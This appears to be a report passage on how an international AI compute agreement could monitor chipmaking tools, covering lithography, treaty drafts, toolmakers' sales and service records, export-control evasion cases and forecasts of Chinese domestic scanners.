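# Monitoring domestically built chipmaking tools under an AI agreement

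## Chipmaking tools and why an AI agreement would track them

Chipmaking tools are the machines that make computer chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. Companies called toolmakers build these machines, and chip factories, or fabs, use them. Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit the computing power used for artificial intelligence, and most of these drafts include some check on AI chip production. The inspectorate, the body that checks compliance, would then want to know which tools exist and where they are running.

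Toolmakers hold much of that knowledge today. A foreign company that supplies a fab keeps sales records, sends engineers and ships spare parts, and the state where the fab stands (the host state) does not fully control what the company learns. If the host state's own industry builds the tools, no foreign supplier collects this information. The main candidates to replace this source are monitoring devices, inspections of toolmakers' plants and limits on production.

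### How a wafer becomes chips

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a polished slice of nearly pure silicon that is usually 300 mm across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li 2023), an explainer from the Dutch toolmaker ASML, describes the steps that follow. A deposition tool lays down a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a layer that reacts to light. A lithography machine, or scanner, shines light through a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and its lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the resist. Part of the resist then washes away, and an etching tool uses gases or chemical baths to cut the exposed pattern into the material below. An implanter may fire ions into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Cleaning tools remove the remaining resist, measurement tools check the result,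 and the steps repeat for the next layer.

A chip has dozens of layers, and according to Li, making one chip takes thousands of steps and more than three months. No single machine can do it all. A lithography scanner only prints patterns in resist, so a fab also needs deposition tools and etching tools, which follow the patterns the scanner prints. The machines for every step other than lithography are called process tools.

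Scanners get most of the attention because they set the size of the smallest features. The usual rule is R = k₁ × λ / NA, where R is half the smallest distance at which lines can repeat, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Better resolution therefore requires shorter wavelengths or larger apertures.

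Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners for fine features use 193 nm light. A lens in air cannot have an aperture above 1, so immersion DUV scanners hold water between the lens and the wafer to exceed that limit. *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007) describes an immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35 and a resolution of 36.5 nm. At that wavelength and aperture, the formula gives a floor of about 36 nm, so immersion had almost reached its physical limit for one exposure nearly two decades ago.

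Chipmakers went further by splitting one dense pattern into several easier ones, which is called multipatterning. In the simplest version, the fab exposes and etches a layer twice, with the second set of lines falling between the first. Samsung moved from two such rounds to three for its 10 nm chips, according to WikiChip Fuse's *VLSI 2018*. Another version, described in imec's *EUV lithography weighing the options for future logic and memory applications*, needs only one lithography step to print guide lines. Extra deposition and etching steps then turn each guide line into several finer ones. Both versions take extra time, and the second moves much of the work from the scanner to the process tools.

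Figures such as "10 nm" are names for process nodes, or generations of manufacturing technology. They no longer refer to the size of anything on the chip. At the 5 nm node, for example, the finest metal lines repeat every 28 to 32 nm, according to imec, a Belgian research centre.

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of the DUV wavelength. In 2017 imec showed that EUV could print lines 32 nm apart in one exposure. Only ASML makes EUV scanners, according to its *Our products*. Older immersion scanners still print most layers of every advanced chip, and even the 3 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, uses EUV on only a handful of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. ASML sold 131 immersion scanners in 2025.

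A fab can also make chips without EUV by using more steps per wafer. Chipmakers produced the 16/14 nm and 10 nm generations with immersion lithography and multipatterning, and Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* describes how they considered the same method for 7 nm. An agreement that tracked only EUV scanners would miss machines that can make 7 nm-class chips, which are good enough for AI work.

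### Why production, and why tools

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the draft in full. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and supervise those above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. To enforce these rules, the parties would need to know where the chips are.

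Chips are much easier to follow from the fab than to find later. They are small, and from a distance a server full of them looks like any other computer. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. If new chips leak out, inspectors have to keep searching, and the search gets harder as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also judges that new production is considerably easier to track than chips already sold.

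Tools are one step further back in the supply chain than chips, and they last longer. An AI chip is typically useful for a few years. A leading chipmaker may use a new scanner for 10 to 15 years before selling it to a firm with less demanding products, according to ASML's *Three decades of PAS 5500*. Powers (2023), in *Revitalization through refurbishment*, reports that about 95% of the lithography systems ASML sold in the previous 30 years were still active. According to ASML's *Refurbished systems*, the company promises support "through 2035 and beyond" for a model it launched in 1991.

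These figures come from a company that sells refurbished machines, and many of the oldest scanners now make sensors and other simple parts unrelated to AI. The 10 to 15 years that scanners spend at the leading edge are a better guide. Even in that time, one scanner can help make several generations of AI chips. A hidden stock of chips would lose value every year, but a state that hid a working set of tools could keep making replacements.

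### Tools in the proposals

Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of chip fabs and other "key inputs to chip production". Monitoring would begin with the fabrication of logic chips and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until each chip reached a declared facility. Fabs that the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The article would also let the treaty's Executive Council cap annual chip production, so that no party builds up enough capacity for a quick breakout.

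The draft treaty treats equipment more strictly than chips. Sales of AI chips within or between member states would be presumed approved. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of the Executive Council, with no presumption of approval, and the Council would weigh the risk that the buyer diverts the equipment or leaves the treaty. Sales of either to buyers outside the treaty would be presumed denied. Scher and colleagues justify the difference by noting that manufacturing capacity yields chips for many years. They worry most about a country that joins, builds up a supply chain and then withdraws.

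Read literally, the consensus rule covers transfers *within* a member state. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, so Washington could block a Chinese toolmaker from selling a scanner to a Chinese fab, and Beijing could block a similar sale within the United States. It is doubtful that either government would accept this. The rule also works only if the Council learns of the sale, and Article VI doesn't set up a register of individual tools that would show it.

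A second difficulty is that the draft lets equipment for advanced chips other than AI chips move freely among members. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some of the processes that make AI chips also make smartphone chips. The same scanner can print both. The draft leaves the definitions to an annex, and unless that annex classed every immersion and EUV scanner as AI equipment, a member could buy scanners to make phone chips and later use them to print AI chips.

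Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches an agreement whose members would report every advanced AI chip to an international organisation, along with "the machines that make them". Members would have to report each item's location, specifications and unique identifier, and keep this information up to date. Baker offers the sketch to show that methods from nuclear arms control could work for such an agreement, and says explicitly that it is not a recommendation.

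Scher and Thiergart (2024) give rough feasibility ratings for such monitoring in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They rate the inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs "High", meaning that there is no major technical obstacle, and estimate that it would take less than a year to design and implement. They rate the tracking of materials and component parts, including EUV machines, "Medium", meaning that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year, and estimate that it would take one to three years to design and implement.

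Both ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11, 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. The order of the two ratings is probably more informative than the number of years. Fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips, and inspectors can visit a plant if they know its address. Tracking thousands of machines and parts on their way to a plant is harder.

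Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the MIRI draft and Scher and Thiergart's report, and sorted their measures for controlling new chips into eleven categories. Six proposals include tracking chip production, three include fab inspections, and only two include export controls on fab equipment. None of the eleven categories is a register of tools or a check on toolmakers. The categories are broad, so some may cover tool monitoring (tracking EUV machines could fall under production tracking), and the comparison does not include Baker's 2023 sketch. Still, most proposals in this literature would monitor chips and fabs, and would control tools mainly through limits on trade.

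This emphasis makes sense while very few companies make the essential tools and chips. Only ASML sells EUV scanners. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten base their confidence on this short list of suppliers, because governments could in the worst case halt their production altogether. They add that controls on fabs weaken as the computing power needed for a violation falls, because smaller and simpler plants would then suffice. They say tracking equipment as well as chips would help to compensate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates monitoring and equipment restrictions as deployable now and cites the export restrictions already in force on ASML's EUV machines. Those restrictions work because buyers have no other supplier.

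Supply is less concentrated than the list suggests. It is most concentrated in EUV, which 7 nm-class chips do not require, and less so in process tools, where several companies in different countries sell etching systems. Scher and colleagues concede that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips. Barnett expects tracking to become substantially harder if the supply chain spreads out, and considers the loss of the ability to track difficult to reverse. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes local chip manufacture as a way to evade the analysis of customs data. Making the tools locally would extend this evasion to the tools themselves, since neither the chips nor the machines that made them would cross a border.

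### Three facts about each tool

Baker's analysis describes three ways a state could secretly produce AI chips. The state could build a secret fab. It could declare a fab to the inspectorate but install undeclared tools there. Or it could declare every tool but understate what the tools produce. To rule out all three, the inspectorate has to know which tools exist, where they are, and how much they produce.

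Inspectors first need to know which tools exist, because every other check starts from a list of them. They can compare a scanner's serial number with a declaration, but visiting a declared fab won't reveal a machine that was sent elsewhere. Baker's remedies for hidden fabs and hidden tools both include monitoring what suppliers sell and what fabs buy, which is easiest when the supplier is a separate company with its own accounts.

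Tools can change location over their lives. Used scanners move from leading chipmakers to smaller ones through resale, and ASML takes some back, dismantles them into modules and rebuilds them. An accurate declaration may be wrong five years later even if no one has cheated, so the inspectorate would need updates as well as a first inventory.

Output is the hardest of the three to establish. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could count the lithography machines in a fab, or measure its floor area, to put an upper bound on the chips it can make. The bound depends heavily on the scanner model. ASML's 2007 immersion scanner processed 131 wafers an hour, while its newer *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* processes 295. Running nonstop, the newer machine would complete about 7,080 exposures a day. If each wafer needed 40 immersion exposures (an illustrative assumption), that would be enough for 177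 finished wafers. If more multipatterning raised the number to 60, it would be enough for 118. Real machines also stop for maintenance and wait for other tools, so to work out actual output, inspectors would need to know how many hours each scanner ran and how many exposures each wafer received.

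## What a foreign toolmaker knows about its machines

A toolmaker can tell inspectors what happens to its machines after they are sold if it meets four conditions. It needs continued access to the machines, either through its staff or through a data connection. It has to keep records, because an engineer's memory of a visit is unreliable a few years later. It must be independent of the host state, which could otherwise order it to keep quiet or lie. And it needs a way to get its records to the inspectorate, such as a law or treaty that provides for disclosure.

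Toolmakers get access to their machines and keep records on them for ordinary commercial reasons. Fabs try to run their scanners around the clock, and ASML says a stopped machine costs thousands of euros a minute. Fabs therefore pay the maker to keep its machines working. Service and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales.

### Sales and export licences

A toolmaker knows which machines it has built, who ordered them and where it delivered them. In 2025 ASML sold 300 new lithography systems and 27 used ones. Sales records are the strongest evidence that a tool exists, and they show where it was first delivered. They give only an upper limit on its output, based on the tool's rated speed.

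A toolmaker's order book alone doesn't always show where its machines are, because a machine can be sold without being delivered. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, once bought an EUV scanner that is still in the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*.

Export licences give a government its own copy of part of a toolmaker's records. According to the *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report, the European Union began in November 2025 to require a licence for any immersion scanner that leaves the Union, as the Netherlands already did. A licence application normally names the intended user, so if a company later altered its own records, they would contradict a document the government holds.

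But licences cover only the sales that the law controls. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that many tools suitable for both older and advanced chips need a US licence only if the Chinese buyer is on a restricted list, so a restricted fab can try to order through a company that is not on the list. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a simpler method, in which the buyer has the tools delivered to a warehouse and later moves them into whichever fab it likes. After the move, the seller's records of where the tools are will be wrong.

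### Installation, service visits and moves

ASML's local branches install, test, maintain and repair its machines, according to ASML's *Field Service Engineer*, an advertisement for a job in the Chinese city of Wuxi. Engineers there document problems in work orders, field service reports and system problem reports. The Guangzhou version of the advertisement describes a more senior engineer, who works inside customers' fabs on difficult repairs, upgrades and installations, and puts together the data for colleagues who take over a problem.

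A service report can show which building a machine was in on a given day, so it is better evidence of location than a sales record, which may be years old. It can also give a rough idea of output, since an engineer can usually tell whether a machine runs constantly or stands idle.

Engineers may also see machines other than the one they came to repair. Patel and colleagues write that Chinese fabs often set up a domestic tool beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both. A visiting engineer could notice the domestic tool, although nothing requires the engineer to record it. The House Select Committee on the CCP applies similar reasoning to Chinese toolmakers. It wants to keep their machines out of any fab that uses American or allied equipment, partly because service contracts would let staff from China into sensitive plants.

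The customer controls much of this access. Engineers arrange their visits with the fab, so it knows when they are coming. It can escort them, keep them out of other rooms and have its own staff do routine maintenance. ASML makes it easier for fabs to do this maintenance by training customers' engineers at centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan, and its Chinese branches are also tasked with passing know-how to the customer. The toolmaker's home government and its allies can also reduce visits, and a US bill, the MATCH Act, would further restrict servicing in China.

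ASML offers a relocation service for its machines that includes planning, engineers and the rental of special tooling. Customers seem to need this help to move EUV scanners. An internal ASML presentation, which Bloomberg obtained and Tom's Hardware summarised, says no customer can dismantle, transport and reinstall one alone, partly because it needs special logistics and handling. Immersion scanners are also hard to move, but ASML has not publicly made the same claim about them. A fab with experienced engineers might move one without ASML, which would then learn of the move only when someone next requested service at the new address.

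### Data from running machines

Telemetry could give the best evidence of output, because a scanner's logs can record its running hours and exposures. ASML uses diagnostic data to predict failures, and its performance-monitoring software looks for lost productivity in customers' fabs. ASML says a newer product, the virtual computing platform, combines all the data from a customer's lithography and measurement systems.

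ASML makes its strongest claims about EUV scanners. According to the internal presentation, these machines communicate continuously with the company, so ASML can notice an interruption or unusual activity. The presentation lists 314 EUV systems operating worldwide and 26 retired, with none in China.

It's much less clear how far the machines in Chinese fabs are connected. According to ASML, China has no EUV scanners, so the claim about continuous communication doesn't apply to any machines there. The scanners that matter in China are immersion DUV models. Having monitoring software doesn't prove that a scanner sends data to ASML, because the software can run on a computer inside the fab without sending anything to the Netherlands. There is no good public evidence on how many DUV scanners in China send data to ASML, how often, or what the data include.

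A fab can limit telemetry by refusing an outside connection, passing the data through a server it controls, or sending logs only when something breaks. These choices also affect what the toolmaker can infer when it receives no data. ASML has a reason to ask why if an EUV scanner that normally sends data all day stops, but it can't infer anything from the lack of data from a DUV scanner that has never been connected.

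In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could disable its machines remotely, which would imply considerable access to them. According to TNW's summary (2024), ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could shut down scanners at TSMC if China attacked Taiwan, reportedly through the software updates that the machines need during maintenance. The shut-off applies to EUV machines, according to the Bangkok Post's version, *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. Bloomberg's report relied on anonymous sources, and both ASML and TSMC declined to comment.

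Even if the report is accurate, it says little about China's DUV scanners. A shut-off that depends on maintenance updates becomes unreliable once the owner stops accepting them. A company could also switch off a machine without knowing what the machine had printed.

### Spare parts and consumables

ASML fills more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours because it keeps stock close to customers' machines. Steady orders for parts are evidence that a machine still runs, and an order from an unexpected address may mean the machine has moved. Some parts wear out with use, so the rate of orders also gives a rough measure of output. Customers send many used parts back, and the maker could learn something from their wear about how heavily the machine was used.

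Fabs cannot easily do without this supply. Patel and colleagues estimated that a US ban on all sales and service involving equipment with any American content would leave existing Chinese fabs severely handicapped within six months, if they could run at all. The three analysts argue for tighter controls and may overestimate the effect, and their estimate dates from October 2024. Still, it suggests that a fab full of foreign tools could not have gone long without contact with its suppliers.

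Even a customer that stays in contact can limit what the toolmaker learns about its machines. The customer can stockpile parts, share one stock among several machines, or strip parts from a retired machine. It can also buy used parts, some of which have reportedly gone into China's EUV prototype. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from outside vendors, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, and those vendors may have other customers.

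Photoresist orders would be a good guide to output because every exposed wafer needs resist, but the orders go to chemical companies and the scanner's maker may never see them. The committee names one Chinese supplier, Zhuhai Cornerstone, that began making such chemicals in China in 2022. Spare parts are better evidence that a machine is active than of how many wafers it has processed.

### What five toolmakers' records showed

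The broadest public use of toolmakers' records is an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which took 11 months to produce. The committee requested data from Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Together these companies have an estimated 80 to 85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment. All five supplied figures for their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025.

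The committee found that Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in fiscal 2024. That was 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue. The committee also compared customer lists and found that eight companies were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers. Five of those eight, including SMIC and the memory maker YMTC, were on US restriction lists.

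Inspectors could use this overlap to check one company's sales against another's, because a fab usually buys its scanners and its process tools from different companies. If a site had bought enough etching tools for a large production line but no scanners, inspectors would have reason to ask where its wafers were going for lithography.

The data on ASML included unit sales as well as revenue. China bought 26% of the immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Across all scanner types, China's share in 2024 was 59% by units but only 36% by revenue, because the machines it bought were cheaper than the EUV models that went elsewhere. An inspectorate that saw only the revenue would have underestimated how many machines China was buying.

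Chinese orders for one immersion scanner, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for two newer models fell to zero under export restrictions. The committee judges the 1980i capable of 7 nm production. The buyers mostly said they wanted it for older kinds of chips. The committee suspects some of these scanners went to advanced production lines, but writes only that Chinese companies "could be diverting them". Sales records could not show which chips the scanners were used for, because the same machine can make both.

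Customer records can also show when new buyers replace old ones. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam Research's sales to companies already under US restrictions fell by about $900 million. Its sales to the larger group of companies that were under restrictions by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suggests that new companies may have replaced those that could no longer buy freely. The US government restricted several of the new companies only in December 2024, after the tools had arrived.

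The committee assumed that the companies' figures were accurate without auditing them, and it did not examine whether any sale broke the law. Some of the data were also too coarse for counting tools. One toolmaker applied between 2021 and 2024 for 196 US licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates, and the government approved 110 of them, but the data did not specify which items the licences covered.

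Two of the committee's recommendations address gaps it found in sales data. It wants toolmakers to inspect fabs regularly to check that tools permitted for older chips are not being used to make advanced ones. It also wants tracking technology in suitable tools so that companies can keep verifying the tools' locations.

### The Applied Materials case

A US enforcement case shows how much detail a company's files can contain. *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, describes 54 shipments and two attempted shipments of ion implanter equipment to SMIC between November 2020 and July 2022. The equipment was worth about $126 million.

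Applied Materials had been building this equipment in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipping it directly to its customers. In September 2020 the US government told the company it needed a licence to send such items to SMIC. Applied Materials then began shipping half-built equipment and the remaining parts to South Korea, where workers finished the equipment, tested it and sent it on to China. The company believed the work in Korea made the equipment a foreign product that needed no American licence, but BIS rejected that reading of the law. Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252 million, which was twice the value of the goods and, according to BIS, the most the law allows.

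BIS could reconstruct the route, the number of machines, their value and the SMIC subsidiaries that received them from company documents and emails. It could also state that SMIC had bought 180 tools from Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020, that all of them went into SMIC's plants in China, and that many still work there. This is roughly what an inspectorate would want to know about which tools exist and where they are.

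The case is less encouraging about a company's willingness to stop a sale or report it. Applied Materials knew the shipments were going to SMIC. Its export software blocked them, and staff overrode the block by hand whenever a shipment passed the company's mistaken checklist. Managers worried about losing the customer. One wrote in January 2021 that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door". Losing the implanter business would have cost $112 million to $150 million a year, and losing all of SMIC's business more than $1 billion.

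The process was also slow. The order came more than three years after the last completed shipment left Korea in June 2022. That delay may be acceptable for a fine, but an inspectorate that fears a sudden build-up of chip production would need the information within weeks.

### Where good records are not enough

Even a perfect record of a tool's location may not show what the tool is used for. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings connected by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track for carrying wafers. One building makes advanced chips and is on the US restricted list. The other officially runs older processes and can import many foreign tools that the first cannot. Patel and colleagues argue that the two buildings form a single fab for production purposes.

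They do not present evidence that wafers for AI chips have crossed the bridge, but the layout would make it easy. Suppose a scanner in the unrestricted building makes 5,000 exposures a day and uses a fifth of them on wafers from the building next door. If each of those wafers needs 40 immersion exposures, those 1,000 exposures are enough for 25 advanced wafers a day. ASML's sales record, the engineer's report and the exposure count could all be accurate without identifying whose wafers the machine had processed. Inspectors would have to treat connected buildings as one site or track the wafers.

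Resale can create a different kind of gap in a toolmaker's records. When ASML resells a used machine itself, it can keep the machine's record unbroken. It sold 38 used lithography systems in 2024. When a fab sells directly to another fab or to a dealer, ASML may not learn of the sale until the new owner asks for parts or service. An owner who never asks could keep the machine out of ASML's records for years, though it would probably break down more often.

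The people who collect the information may not be independent of the host state. ASML is a Dutch company, but its engineers in Wuxi and Guangzhou are subject to Chinese law. Beijing could forbid them to pass certain records abroad, or pressure them individually. State-owned companies also provided 69% of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. When a state-owned fab restricts an engineer's visit, it is hard to tell whether the customer or the government wanted the restriction.

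Export controls can add to this dependence on local staff. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that Lam Research could lawfully sell a certain etching chamber from its Malaysian factory to an advanced Chinese fab, as long as no US persons took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. The US government has since extended its controls to tools from Malaysia. Under such an arrangement, the company's home government has the most difficulty questioning the employees who know the most about the machine.

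Finally, a toolmaker has commercial reasons not to check too closely on its customers. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's system revenue in 2024. A supplier that asks awkward questions may lose the next order to a competitor, and one that reports the answers may lose the customer. The committee wants BIS to act against companies that avoid responsibility because they sold through a middleman. Such action would give toolmakers a stronger reason to check, but they would still decide how thoroughly to do it.

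### From the company to an inspectorate

No treaty has ever relied on a toolmaker to report on its machines. The disclosures to Congress and BIS went only to the US government, which used them to limit China's access to technology. A fab that expects a visiting engineer's notes to reach the US government has good reason to restrict the visit. Under an AI agreement, the host state would have to consent to the reporting, order its fabs to allow it and protect the engineers who do it. In return, it would presumably want limits on what the inspectorate passed to other governments.

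The inspectorate would also need the underlying records, not just the company's word. In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company said it had never shipped one there. ASML added that the machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so it could hardly be moved or run without the company's knowledge. US officials claimed to have signs that ASML was not acting in good faith, but neither they nor the Commerce Department published any evidence.

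ASML's position was probably as strong as a toolmaker's can be. It is the only maker of these scanners, it has built only 340, including those now retired, and it says it knows where each one is. Even so, it had to prove a negative to a government that doubted its motives. An inspectorate could have settled most of the dispute with a list of serial numbers, the connection logs and a right to visit the machines, which are few enough for inspectors to see every one.

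Foreign toolmakers' records are a weaker basis for monitoring immersion scanners and process tools in China. They are good evidence of which tools the companies sold and who first received them. They are fairly good evidence of where the tools are now, as long as the owners keep buying service. They are weak evidence of output unless the fab shares its machine data, and they may not show whose chips the tools are making. The companies are independent enough of Beijing to be worth asking, but they depend on Chinese customers for revenue and on local staff for much of their information. Their records would be valuable to an inspectorate that could check them against each other and against its own visits, but they would not replace inspection.

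## How outside knowledge is lost: domestic tools and servicing bans

Outsiders can lose track of China's chipmaking machines in two ways. A fab can buy a domestic machine, which no foreign toolmaker will have a record of. Or a foreign toolmaker can stop servicing a machine it has already sold, usually because a government requires it to, and its records of that machine then become less reliable every year. In December 2026 Chinese fabs were buying more and more domestic process tools but still relied on foreign scanners, and the US Congress was close to restricting the servicing of those scanners.

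### Etching, deposition and cleaning

Chinese toolmakers have made the most progress with process tools. Their sales have risen sharply as chipmakers respond to export controls by adopting domestic etching, deposition and cleaning machines, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and the publication The Substrate.

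The MATCH Act, the US bill that would restrict servicing, gives a rough idea of which foreign tools China still needs. The version introduced in April 2026, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), names ten toolmakers that its sponsors consider important to China's advanced chip production. They include AMEC (etching tools), Piotech (deposition tools) and ACM Research (cleaning tools). The bill also lists machines that the United States and its allies should withhold from the whole of China. Besides immersion scanners, these include tools for etching at very low temperatures, depositing cobalt, and making the vertical connections through stacked chips that high-bandwidth memory depends on. The sponsors want tighter controls and may have drawn the list too widely, but it suggests that China's progress in process tools is uneven.

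Some domestic tools also depend on foreign components. A later version of the bill, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have US agencies consider controls on electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place, and on the generators that power the plasma in an etching tool. It also mentions optics, lasers and DUV light sources. A foreign company that sells such a component to a Chinese toolmaker learns something about how many machines the toolmaker is building, but probably won't learn which fab receives them.

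Domestic process tools also weaken the cross-check between foreign toolmakers' sales records. If a fab buys its etching tools from AMEC, those records will not show that it has etching tools but no scanners.

### Immersion scanners

Scanners are much harder to replace. ASML had 98.7% of the world market for immersion scanners in 2024 and Nikon had the rest, according to figures that the AI Futures Project cites.

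SMEE, the older of China's main scanner makers, has worked on DUV machines since 2002. The only scanners it has sold steadily are i-line models, which use 365 nm light and print much coarser patterns than DUV machines. A model with 248 nm light earned about $50 million in the early 2010s, before SMEE dropped it for lack of interest. In 2011 the company built a prototype that used 193 nm light without immersion, but has sold almost none. Most of its customers use its machines to package finished chips. In 2025 SMEE moved the packaging business into a new company, AMIES, and kept the work on scanners for making chips.

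SMEE is reportedly also developing a scanner for 28 nm chips, the SSA800, but the AI Futures Project found little evidence for it beyond statements and rumours. A shareholder announced in December 2023 that the company had succeeded, then promptly deleted the post. Claims about how much of an SMEE machine comes from Chinese suppliers mean little unless the company specifies the model, because a packaging machine built almost entirely from Chinese parts would not show that SMEE could build an immersion scanner that way.

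Yuliangsheng seems to be moving faster. Its parent company, SiCarrier, grew out of Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28 nm scanners and that the toolmaker hoped to begin mass production as early as 2027.

In July 2026 Reuters reported, citing a source, that China had started producing its own immersion scanners. Two days later, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) identified the company. In October, in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) wrote that leading Chinese chipmakers might receive a machine before the end of the year, but that the new tools were not yet ready for production. Before a fab can rely on a new scanner, it has to install the machine, run real wafers through it and work with the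 maker to correct faults, which can take years.

Even if Chinese companies delivered a dozen immersion scanners in their first year, that would be less than a tenth of the 131 that ASML sold in 2025, and the machines would probably be slower and less reliable. So far, a foreign company has sold nearly every immersion scanner that matters in China.

### When domestic scanners could take over

The AI Futures Project forecast when Chinese immersion scanners capable of 7 nm production and Chinese EUV scanners capable of 5 nm production would enter large-scale commercial use. It measured how long similar progress took elsewhere and added that time to a Chinese starting date.

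One method compares how long whole industries take to reach the same milestone. Nikon delivered the first DUV research machine in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production with immersion scanners 30 years later, in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. Counting from ASML's first 248 nm scanner in 1991 instead shortens the interval to 27 years. SMEE sold its first 248 nm scanner in 2011, so this version gives 2038.

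The other method compares individual machines. The AI Futures Project judged that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was roughly equal to ASML's scanners of 2007. ASML shipped the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, eight years after 2007, and TSMC began commercial production of those chips after eleven. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2033 and 2036. The estimates from both methods have midpoints close to 2035.

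For EUV, the industry method uses the 23 years between the formation of an American research consortium in 1997 and TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. Adding 23 years gives 2038 if the count starts in 2015, when a Chinese industrial plan made domestic EUV a goal, or 2044 if it starts in 2021, when Huawei and others began more serious work. The machine-by-machine method gives 2037 to 2039.

The July 2026 news is consistent with this forecast, because a first production run is far short of large-scale commercial use at 7 nm. Yuliangsheng's planned 2027 machine would probably resemble an ASML model from 2009, according to the AI Futures Project. That model could make 28 nm chips, and possibly finer ones with many defects.

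Estimates published since June have not brought the date forward. James gives 2038 for the first viable domestic scanner capable of 7 nm production. That is also the latest year in the AI Futures range for immersion scanners, so the two estimates may not be independent. Chiu also judges that the new tools aren't ready. The most optimistic forecast came slightly earlier, in March 2026, when Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV tools by 2030. Several Chinese academics and industry executives have proposed a similar target, a trial 7 nm production line built entirely from domestic equipment by about 2030. If a trial line were running by then, large-scale use could still be a few years away.

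The forecast's main weakness is that it relies almost entirely on ASML's history. Chinese engineers already know which approaches worked, and some of them used to work for ASML. They may also get much more help from AI than ASML's engineers had, which the historical intervals don't reflect. On the other hand, Chinese fabs have been reluctant to risk their output on domestic scanners, and their suppliers of lenses and light sources have less experience than ASML's. The AI Futures Project treats its dates as starting points to be adjusted for such considerations.

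Domestic scanners could matter to an AI agreement before 2035. A commercial fab needs scanners that work quickly and produce few faulty chips, but a government that wanted a secret supply of AI chips might accept slow machines and throw away most of the wafers. A foreign toolmaker would have no record of even the first domestic scanner, whether or not it was commercially useful.

### The EUV prototype

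Chinese engineers also have a prototype EUV scanner, which Reuters described in December 2025. The government runs the project, apparently with extensive help from Huawei. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, the machine can produce some EUV light but is still far from making working chips.

The prototype reportedly contains parts from old ASML machines, from ASML's suppliers, and from DUV scanners made by Nikon and Canon. Around 100 recent graduates take components apart and try to reproduce them. Buyers obtained some parts second-hand through chains of intermediary companies that hid the final customer. ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else, so an honest supplier may have no record of the project.

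Foreign parts are a poorer source of information than a foreign toolmaker. A supplier that sells lenses openly to a Chinese toolmaker could report how many it sold, but a dealer who buys an old scanner and sells it in pieces may not know where the pieces end up. Imported photoresist would still be a source of information, since Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the resist for DUV scanners.

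### How many foreign scanners China has

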